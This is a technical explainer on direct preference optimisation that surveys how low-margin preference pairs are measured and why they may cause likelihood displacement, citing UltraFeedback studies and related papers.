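# Filtering Out or Keeping Low-Margin Preference Pairs in Direct Preference Optimisation

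## Background: how DPO learns from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a large language model (LLM) on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to give responses numerical scores, then uses reinforcement learning to move the language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

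The binary label in a preference pair records which response an annotator rated higher, but not by how much. In many pairs the two responses get nearly equal scores, and researchers disagree about whether these low-margin pairs help or harm DPO training.

### From ratings to pairs

Much open research on DPO uses pairs that an LLM has rated, most often from the UltraFeedback dataset. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six existing datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 and Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each instruction, they picked four models at random to write one response each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each score. All four responses went into one prompt to keep the scoring consistent. In a separate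 pass, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall rating.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned four rated responses into a preference pair by taking the response with the highest mean score as chosen and picking one of the other three at random as rejected. Later work has widely adopted this method. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring response would have produced wider margins, but the team wanted diverse data and a harder objective for DPO. As a result, the rejected response is the second-best of the four one time in three. The converted dataset has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the conversion also reduces four ratings to a single preference label, so one response is marked as preferred even when the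 ratings conflict.

Researchers often use a smaller dataset, Argilla-7k, alongside UltraFeedback. It holds about 7,000 pairs from several existing sources, also with scores from LLMs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it as small but high-quality in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*.

Two invented pairs show how much the margin between responses can vary. Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?" One response gives eight and adds that insects have six. The other gives six, on the grounds that spiders are insects. An LLM annotator might rate them 9 and 2, and nobody would dispute the label. Now suppose the prompt asks for the subject line of an email about moving a meeting. One response is "Can we move our meeting to Thursday?" and the other is "Moving our meeting to Thursday?" If the annotator rated them 8 and 7.5, the first would be labelled as the chosen response,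 but a second annotator could easily reverse the order.

### From the Bradley-Terry model to the DPO loss

DPO starts from an assumption about where labels come from. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, an annotator picks the first with probability

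$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards matters. With a difference of 3, the better response wins about 95% of the time; with a difference of 0.1, it wins about 52% of the time. Under this model the label on a low-margin pair is close to a coin toss, even if the annotator is doing nothing wrong.

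RLHF estimates $r$ from the labels and then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two models give to responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the models agree and grows as $\pi$ moves further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

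This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive as follows. Written as a single expectation, the objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$, and the reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. That product does not sum to one over all responses, so the derivation divides it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is

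$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

As a recipe for training this is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The trick is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The probability of a label now depends only on the best model and the reference model. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the likelihood of the labels. For a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

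$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l), \qquad \hat r_i = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big] \;\text{ for } i = w, l.$$

The implicit rewards $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are each $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and under the reference model. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ can be left out because it depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by such a term produce the same preferences and the same best model.

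For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −120 to −115 and lowered that of the rejected response from −118 to −121. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.3, so their difference is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.37. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair in the dataset.

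A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move much further from the reference model before the loss levels off. To reach a difference of 1 in implicit reward, the model must shift the log-odds between the two responses, relative to the reference model, by 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 100 at $\beta = 0.01$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, Tunstall and colleagues used 0.1, and Gao and colleagues used 0.01.

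The loss does not include the annotator's ratings. It starts at 0.69 for both the spider pair and the email pair, and for both it keeps falling as the difference in implicit reward grows, no matter how large that difference already is. If many annotators had labelled the same pair, their split votes would keep the difference near its Bradley-Terry value. UltraFeedback supplies only one label per pair, so nothing within the pair itself limits the difference.

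Two related losses treat the gap between the chosen and rejected responses differently from DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits to Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards the same fixed value for every pair. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and adds a target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

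### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the older and plainer way to train on a response. For a response of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and minimising it raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. The formula contains no second response and no reference model.

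SFT normally comes before DPO and produces the reference model. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 dialogues before running DPO on UltraFeedback, and when they skipped the fine-tuning, the model learned nothing from the preference data. SFT can also train on a preference pair, using the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one. A wrong label on a near-tie does less harm in SFT, where the model imitates the slightly worse of two similar answers, than in DPO, which trains the model to favour that answer over the better one.

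### How common close calls are

Near-ties make up a large part of both UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and Argilla-7k. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half the pairs in each dataset have a rating margin below 1.0, where the margin is the difference between the scores an LLM annotator gave the two responses. The paper's counts for UltraFeedback suggest that this half includes pairs at exactly 1.0, since 18,653 pairs (roughly 30%) have a margin below 1 and 30,653 (50%) have one below 1.5. These include 7,387 pairs with a margin below 0.5, which are presumably exact ties because the ratings in the paper's examples move in steps of half a point.

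One of the printed ties comes from a prompt that asks for a creative replacement for a word in a sentence. Both responses use "infuse", and they differ only in whether they infuse ideas "into" or "to" a brainstorming session. GPT-4 gave both 8.0. The dataset still marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and DPO applies the same loss to this pair as to any other.

The ratings in these examples run as high as 10, so they cannot be averages of the 1-to-5 aspect scores. They are probably the overall ratings, which GPT-4 assigned to one response at a time. Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained with the overall ratings reached 62.0% accuracy on one set of human comparisons, against 65.2% for a version trained with the aspect scores. They suggested that scoring responses separately lets the standard shift between them. A half-point gap between two responses may reflect little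 more than such a shift.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model's preference matched the label in only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some labels are arbitrary or rest on near-identical responses. Reward models also make mistakes, so some labels in the remaining 20–30% may be correct. A pair with a small margin on one measure may also have a larger margin on another.

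### What to do with a low-margin pair

Most experiments on this question use an LLM judge to score the trained models. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge picks the better of two answers to each of 805 questions, one from the trained model and one from GPT-4-Turbo. The results can optionally be corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of comparison against an older GPT-4. In MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer in a two-turn conversation on a ten-point scale.

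A developer who finds a low-margin pair in the training data has five main options. The simplest is to discard it. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the pairs with the largest margins, while Gao and colleagues remove the pairs that models trained on other parts of the data fail to order. The developer can also keep the pair unchanged, as standard DPO does. Tunstall and colleagues accepted such pairs when they picked rejected responses at random. A third option is to soften the label, so that the loss treats the chosen response as better with a probability of, say, 0.6 instead of 1. The developer can also move the pair to the end of training, after the model has learned from clearer ones, or drop the comparison and train on the chosen response alone with the SFT loss, as Pang and colleagues propose.

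## How the margin of a pair is measured

Papers on low-margin pairs use at least six measures of how close the two responses in a pair are. Two compare scores that an annotator or a reward model gave the responses, three depend on how a model trained with DPO ranks them, and one compares only the texts. Different measures often identify different pairs as low-margin, so researchers who argue about low-margin pairs are not always discussing the same ones.

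### Scores from an annotator or a reward model

The rating margin is the simplest measure. If an LLM annotator gave the chosen response a score of $s_w$ and the rejected one a score of $s_l$, the margin is

$$M = s_w - s_l.$$

Pang and colleagues use the difference in ratings by default because datasets such as UltraFeedback include ratings. This margin is never negative, since dataset builders label the higher-rated response as chosen. It also doesn't reflect how high the ratings are, so a pair of excellent responses rated 9 each and a pair of poor ones rated 3 each both have a margin of zero. If a dataset has no ratings, someone must produce them first. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses in a dataset that contained only reward-model scores.

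The explicit reward margin replaces the ratings with the scores of a separate reward model $r$:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

Computing the explicit margin requires running the reward model once on each response. Deng and colleagues call it the external margin and used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, then the best reward model of its size on the RewardBench leaderboard. The margin is negative when the reward model scores the response marked as rejected higher than the chosen one, which cannot happen if the same model assigned the labels. Reward models do not share a common scale, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another.

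### The implicit reward margin

The implicit reward margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards in the DPO loss:

$$m_{\text{im}} = \hat r_w - \hat r_l.$$

The margin is positive when training has raised the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. Computing it takes four forward passes per pair, because the trained model and the reference model each process both responses.

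*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the implicit margin is zero for every pair before training starts. A developer who wants to sort the data before training therefore has to get the margin from another model or formula.

To measure the margin, Deng and colleagues train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and compare it before and after training. They leave out $\beta$, which doesn't affect how a single model ranks the pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a public DPO-trained Llama-3-8B model and its SFT checkpoint, then train different models on the pairs they select. Huang and colleagues use SimPO's reward instead, which needs no reference model. SimPO's reward depends on how probable each response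 is under the current model, whereas DPO's depends on how much preference training has changed that probability, so the two can rank pairs differently.

### Validation loss and learned step

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by the DPO loss on pairs that a model has not trained on. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train one model on each half with DPO, and use each model to score the half it has not seen. They do this three times with new splits. The procedure yields six scoring models, and every pair gets a loss from three of them. (Gao and colleagues call these "reference models", but they are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO loss.) The validation loss is the average:

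$$\text{VL} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} -\log \sigma\big(m_{\text{im}}^{(k)}\big),$$

where $m_{\text{im}}^{(k)}$ is the implicit margin under the $k$-th model that did not train on the pair.

For a single model, sorting pairs by loss gives the same order as sorting them by implicit margin, but reversed, because the loss falls steadily as the margin rises. A margin of zero corresponds to a loss of 0.69, and a higher loss means that the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. Averaging the loss over three models changes the order slightly. The main benefit of using a model that was not trained on the pair is that it cannot have memorised the pair's label.

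No natural cut-off separates easy pairs from difficult ones. Different base models produce losses on different scales, so Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss and define those above a chosen percentile as difficult.

They treat validation loss as a cheap stand-in for another measure, the learned step. This is the training step after which the implicit margin of a held-out pair stays above a threshold $\delta$:

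$$\text{LS} = \min\big\{\,t_0 : m_{\text{im}}^{(t)} > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\big\}, \qquad \delta = 0.4.$$

A pair that the model orders correctly at step 50 but gets wrong again at step 400 counts as learned only after step 400. The threshold is also fairly high, requiring a shift of 40 in the log-odds between the two responses at Gao and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.01.

To test whether a pair's learned step is consistent across training runs, Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 runs, training each of four models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on ten random subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run. But computing the learned step means evaluating the model after every update, which is impractical for a whole dataset. Validation loss needs only the finished models, and its average correlated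 with the average learned step at 0.9258, 0.9227, 0.9336 and 0.9283 for the four models. The agreement is not very surprising, since both measures are built from the implicit margin on held-out pairs, but it justifies using validation loss, which takes less computation.

### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar content end up close together. The embedding distance of a pair is the distance between the vectors of its two responses, for example

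$$d = 1 - \cos\big(e(y_w), e(y_l)\big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding model. Pang and colleagues used an open model called BGE. This measure takes no account of which response is better, and swapping the labels would leave it unchanged.

### One pair under six measures

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the chosen response is "17 × 24 = 408", which is correct, and the rejected one is "17 × 24 = 418". The numbers below are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$.

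| Measure | Inputs for this pair | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating margin | ratings of 9 and 2 | 7 | easy |
| Explicit reward margin | reward scores of 4.1 and 1.2 | 2.9 | easy |
| Implicit reward margin | log-probability up by 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.9 for the rejected one | −0.04 | near-tie |
| Validation loss | implicit margins of −0.04, 0.02 and −0.10 from three models | 0.71 | difficult |
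| Learned step | implicit margin never stays above 0.4 | not learned | difficult |
| Embedding distance | texts that differ in one digit | close to 0 | near-tie |

The pair is clear-cut for the annotator and the reward model because both can multiply. Other training data has taught the small model to answer such questions with a bare equation. This has raised the probability of both responses, but the model cannot identify which product is correct.

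A pair with a small rating margin can also have a large margin under a model. The two email subject lines, rated 8 and 7.5, differ by only half a point. But if the chosen responses elsewhere in the dataset are usually complete sentences, a model trained on that data may score "Can we move our meeting to Thursday?" much higher than the other subject line.

### How far the measures agree

Pang and colleagues report that, on UltraFeedback, the rating margin has a clear positive correlation with two of the alternatives, the explicit reward margin and validation loss, and a negative one with a third, embedding distance. They show this in plots and give no coefficients. The result for validation loss is hard to interpret because a low loss marks an easy pair, so the correlation should be negative if pairs with wide rating margins are the easy ones. Pang and colleagues still treat the positive correlation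 as a sign that the two measures agree.

Gao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after sorting pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss. They compared the three groups on response length, the margin from a reward model called ArmoRM, and the margin between GPT-4's ratings. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward margins, but the distributions overlapped too much for any of these measures to identify difficult pairs reliably.

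Both findings could be true, since a trend across 60,000 pairs is compatible with a great deal of scatter. The scatter matters more for decisions about individual pairs, and Deng and colleagues' results agree with Gao and colleagues' on this point. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins, on UltraFeedback and on the other datasets they examined. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. Validation loss is a function of the implicit margin, so if explicit margins correlate only weakly with implicit margins, they are unlikely to correlate strongly with validation loss.

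Explicit margins from different reward models can also conflict. Deng and colleagues examined pairs made up of the responses that one reward model scored highest and lowest among several. Many of these pairs were ambiguous under a second reward model with a similar RewardBench score.

Implicit margins from different models agree much better with each other. Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the margins from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Argilla-7k, and most pairs that were easy for a smaller model were also easy for the larger ones. A small model can therefore do much of the sorting for a larger one. However, the models can agree and still be wrong about which response is better, because models trained on the same preference data also pick up the same habits from it.

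The negative correlation with embedding distance means that pairs with a wide rating margin tend to have more similar embeddings. Pang and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and suspect a weakness in the embedding model. A simpler possible explanation is that a wrong answer to a prompt often uses nearly the same words as a right one, as in the multiplication example, while two good answers to an open question, such as a request for a short story, may have almost nothing in common. If so, embedding distance would not measure preference even with a better embedding model.

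### Near-zero margins, negative margins and near-identical texts

The phrase "low margin" can refer to a margin near zero, to a negative margin or to two texts that are almost the same.

A margin near zero means that the person or model scoring the responses could hardly separate them. Sometimes the responses are equally good, and sometimes one is better but the scorer is unable to tell. Gao and colleagues show a pair from around the 60th percentile of validation loss for Mistral-7B, roughly where they saw performance begin to decline. The prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is too small by a factor of about ten, a difference that is obvious to anyone who checks with a calculator.

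A negative margin means that the model prefers the rejected response, perhaps strongly. Either the model or the label may be wrong. In one of the pairs with the highest validation loss in Gao and colleagues' study, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line of travel copy. The rejected response contains only the punctuated line, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested paragraph about the scenery of the Inside Passage. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model's implicit margin of −5.5 favoured the correct one.

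Whether a study keeps the sign of the margin affects how it ranks pairs with negative margins. Huang and colleagues use absolute values, both on their own and in their alignment potential metric, which subtracts the implicit margin from the explicit one, so they treat an implicit margin of −5.5 as large. Qi and colleagues keep the sign, so the same pair would rank among those with the smallest margins, and they train on the lowest 10%. If the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score in more than a tenth of the dataset, this selection contains only pairs with negative margins. Gao and colleagues discard pairs from the same end of the ranking, although they use a different scoring model.

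Deng and colleagues show that pairs with near-zero margins and pairs with negative margins behave differently in training. They trained models on separate subsets: the pairs with the most positive margins, those with the most negative, and a random sample with margins close to zero (between −1 and 1 for explicit and implicit margins). The loss fell equally quickly on the most positive and most negative pairs, but levelled off at a much higher value on the near-zero pairs. So a pair with a strongly negative margin is difficult only for a model trained on other data, since a model trained on the pair itself readily learns the reversed preference.

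Two responses can be nearly identical in text whether or not they differ in quality. Such pairs often have small implicit margins because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each token's term depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to that point. The terms before the first difference are therefore the same for both responses and cancel in the margin. In the multiplication example, everything up to the equals sign cancels, so the margin depends on very few tokens. It can still be large if the model gives one of those tokens a very low probability.

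### Computing time

Pang and colleagues timed three ways to score 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs on eight H100 GPUs. The rating margin took no time, and the DPO losses for Gao and colleagues' method took about 20 minutes. CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, took about 50 minutes. One training run on the full dataset took about 40 minutes on the same hardware.

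The figure of zero for ratings excludes GPT-4's work, which the makers of UltraFeedback had already paid for. The 20-minute figure is probably incomplete too, since training six scoring models on half the data each amounts to three full training runs, or two hours at Pang and colleagues' speed. Gao and colleagues' own estimate for reproducing their method on a 7B model is about 8 H100 GPU-hours, or one hour on eight GPUs.

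Explicit margins also take compute to measure. Deng and colleagues needed about two hours on four A100 GPUs to score 100,000 responses with a reward model. At that rate, the roughly 122,000 responses in UltraFeedback's pairs would take about two and a half hours. Whichever measure developers choose, they can store and reuse the scores, so trying another threshold requires only a new training run.

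## Why low-margin pairs can destabilise DPO training

The arguments against low-margin pairs concern label noise and the effect of DPO training on two similar responses. Pang and colleagues say that such pairs often cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable during training even as its margin over the rejected one grows. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this can happen.

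### The gradient and its weight

The model affects the loss on a pair only through the implicit reward margin. Write $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, which are their implicit rewards divided by $\beta$. The margin is then

$$m_{\text{im}} = \beta\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \rho_w - \rho_l,$$

where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio gap.

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the frozen reference model adds nothing to the derivative of $\Delta$. The chain rule then gives

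$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters along the bracket, which raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})$ is the pair's weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ it takes these values:

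| Log-ratio gap | Implicit margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 |

The DPO loss gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates well, and more weight than at the start of training to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. This is useful when the labels are right, but it also means that mislabelled pairs, which should have no weight, can get the most.

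*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair starts with an implicit margin of zero and therefore a weight of 0.5. The weight alone therefore cannot explain instability early in training. Later, the weights of clear pairs shrink while those of pairs the model cannot separate stay near 0.5, so low-margin pairs make up a growing share of the gradient.

Even this effect is weak at the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Pang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used. A gap of 20 then gives a weight of 0.45, a gap of −20 gives 0.55, and the weight falls to 0.12 only when the gap reaches 200. Pairs differ more importantly in the bracketed term, where the two gradients may point in nearly the same direction.

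### How both responses can lose probability

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small step of size $\eta$ does to each response:

$$\delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

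with $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m_{\text{im}})$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step widens the gap as intended. But the chosen response gets less probable whenever the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$. If the responses have little in common and the inner product is 1, the chosen log-probability rises by $3C$ and the rejected one falls by $8C$. If they are similar and the inner product is 5, both log-probabilities fall, the chosen by $C$ and the rejected by $4C$. The gap between them also grows more slowly in the second case, by $3C$ instead of $11C$.

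Similarity alone cannot make the chosen response less likely. The rejected response must also have the longer gradient, because the inner product of two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Yuan and colleagues found that it often did.

The email pair shows where the overlap comes from. "Can we move our meeting to Thursday?" and "Moving our meeting to Thursday?" begin differently and then share an ending. Yuan and colleagues analyse a simpler version, two responses of equal length that differ in one token:

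1. Before the differing token, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their gradients cancel and nothing changes.
2. At the differing token, the chosen token becomes more probable and the rejected token less so.
3. After it, the same tokens follow two slightly different beginnings. The update raises their probability after one beginning and lowers it after the other.

The third step causes the damage. Suppose the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen beginning and 0.7 after the rejected one. The gradient on a token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is one minus its probability, so the upward push from the chosen response is 0.1 and the downward push from the rejected one is 0.3. Because the contexts are so similar, both pushes act on much the same parameters, and together they make the token less probable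 in both responses. If the shared ending is long enough, these losses outweigh the gain at the differing token. This argument assumes that the model gives the ending a higher probability after the chosen beginning, which may not be true for every pair.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen log-probability rose. When both responses continued with "sentiment", it fell, and it fell further with "sentiment based on my judgement". In a format with shared words on both sides, the gradients at "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those at some shared tokens were almost parallel.

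### Edit distance and the DPOP loss

The link between similarity and displacement goes back to Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* (2024). As Yuan and colleagues recount, Pal and colleagues saw chosen responses lose probability when the edit distance within pairs was small, meaning that a few changes would turn one response into the other. Their remedy, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

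$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)]\big).$$

DPOP's penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Suppose training has lowered the chosen log-probability by 3 and the rejected one by 10, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$. Under DPO, the gap is 7 and the loss is 0.40. DPOP subtracts 15 from the gap, which raises the loss to 1.17. The penalty also multiplies the chosen gradient by $1 + \lambda$, which is 6 here, so the chosen response now falls only if the inner product exceeds $6\|g_w\|^2$. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on summarisation data, the chosen log-probability fell under DPO and rose under DPOP.

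### Where the probability goes

When both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if those other responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

One experiment reduced DPO to a minimal case, with one prompt and two single-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After training to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" in the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". The preferred response also lost probability when the two responses were opposites. Training Llama-3-8B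 to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, although much of it went to variants such as "yes".

These results seem to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' single-word test, in which the chosen response became more likely. Yuan and colleagues' theory for that case assumes that the model's hidden states are fixed and only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues let the hidden states change, which explains how "Yes" can become more likely. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Whatever the vectors have in common, perhaps including their negative meaning, cancels out, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the logit of "Yes" more than that of "No".

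For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score should mean more displacement.

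To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from lowest to highest. They trained three models on each subset separately, with three runs per subset. The ranking matched the change in chosen log-probability perfectly. Chosen responses gained probability in the low-CHES subsets and lost a lot in the high-CHES ones. When the pairs were ranked by edit distance instead, the ranking did not predict the change, and chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset. A small edit distance may therefore be a poor predictor of displacement in ordinary data, even though it causes displacement in Yuan and colleagues' constructed pairs.

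CHES partly measures length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states on UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. In high-CHES pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. This fits the earlier condition that the rejected gradient must have the larger norm, but it means a high score does not always indicate similar content.

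The most serious damage appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues had each model generate two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They labelled refusals as better than non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO training, which was meant only to teach refusal, lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

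Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues take DPO's success on general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there.

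### Explanations that do not rest on similarity

Later work confirms that chosen responses often become less probable, but much of it attributes the drop to other causes. The main alternative explanation is the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely.

Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and that one gradient step of size 1 on the logits pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. Only the most probable token gains, and the two in the middle lose probability although the update did not target them. If the step instead pushes down the token at 0.70, all three others gain. When the chosen and rejected tokens compete in the same context, the upward push on the chosen token more than offsets any probability it loses from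 the push on the rejected one. The later tokens of the rejected response appear in their own contexts, where there is no upward push to offset the loss.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect on the small model Pythia-410M, using 5,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most probable tokens rose by 5.85. When they shrank the rejected response's term in the loss once its average token probability fell below about 0.1, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.17 instead. However, they trained for five or six epochs, which gives rejected responses more time to become very improbable than the single epoch common in work on UltraFeedback. They also applied the change to every pair with an improbable rejected response,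 whether or not the two responses were similar, so the result does not rule out similarity as a contributing cause.

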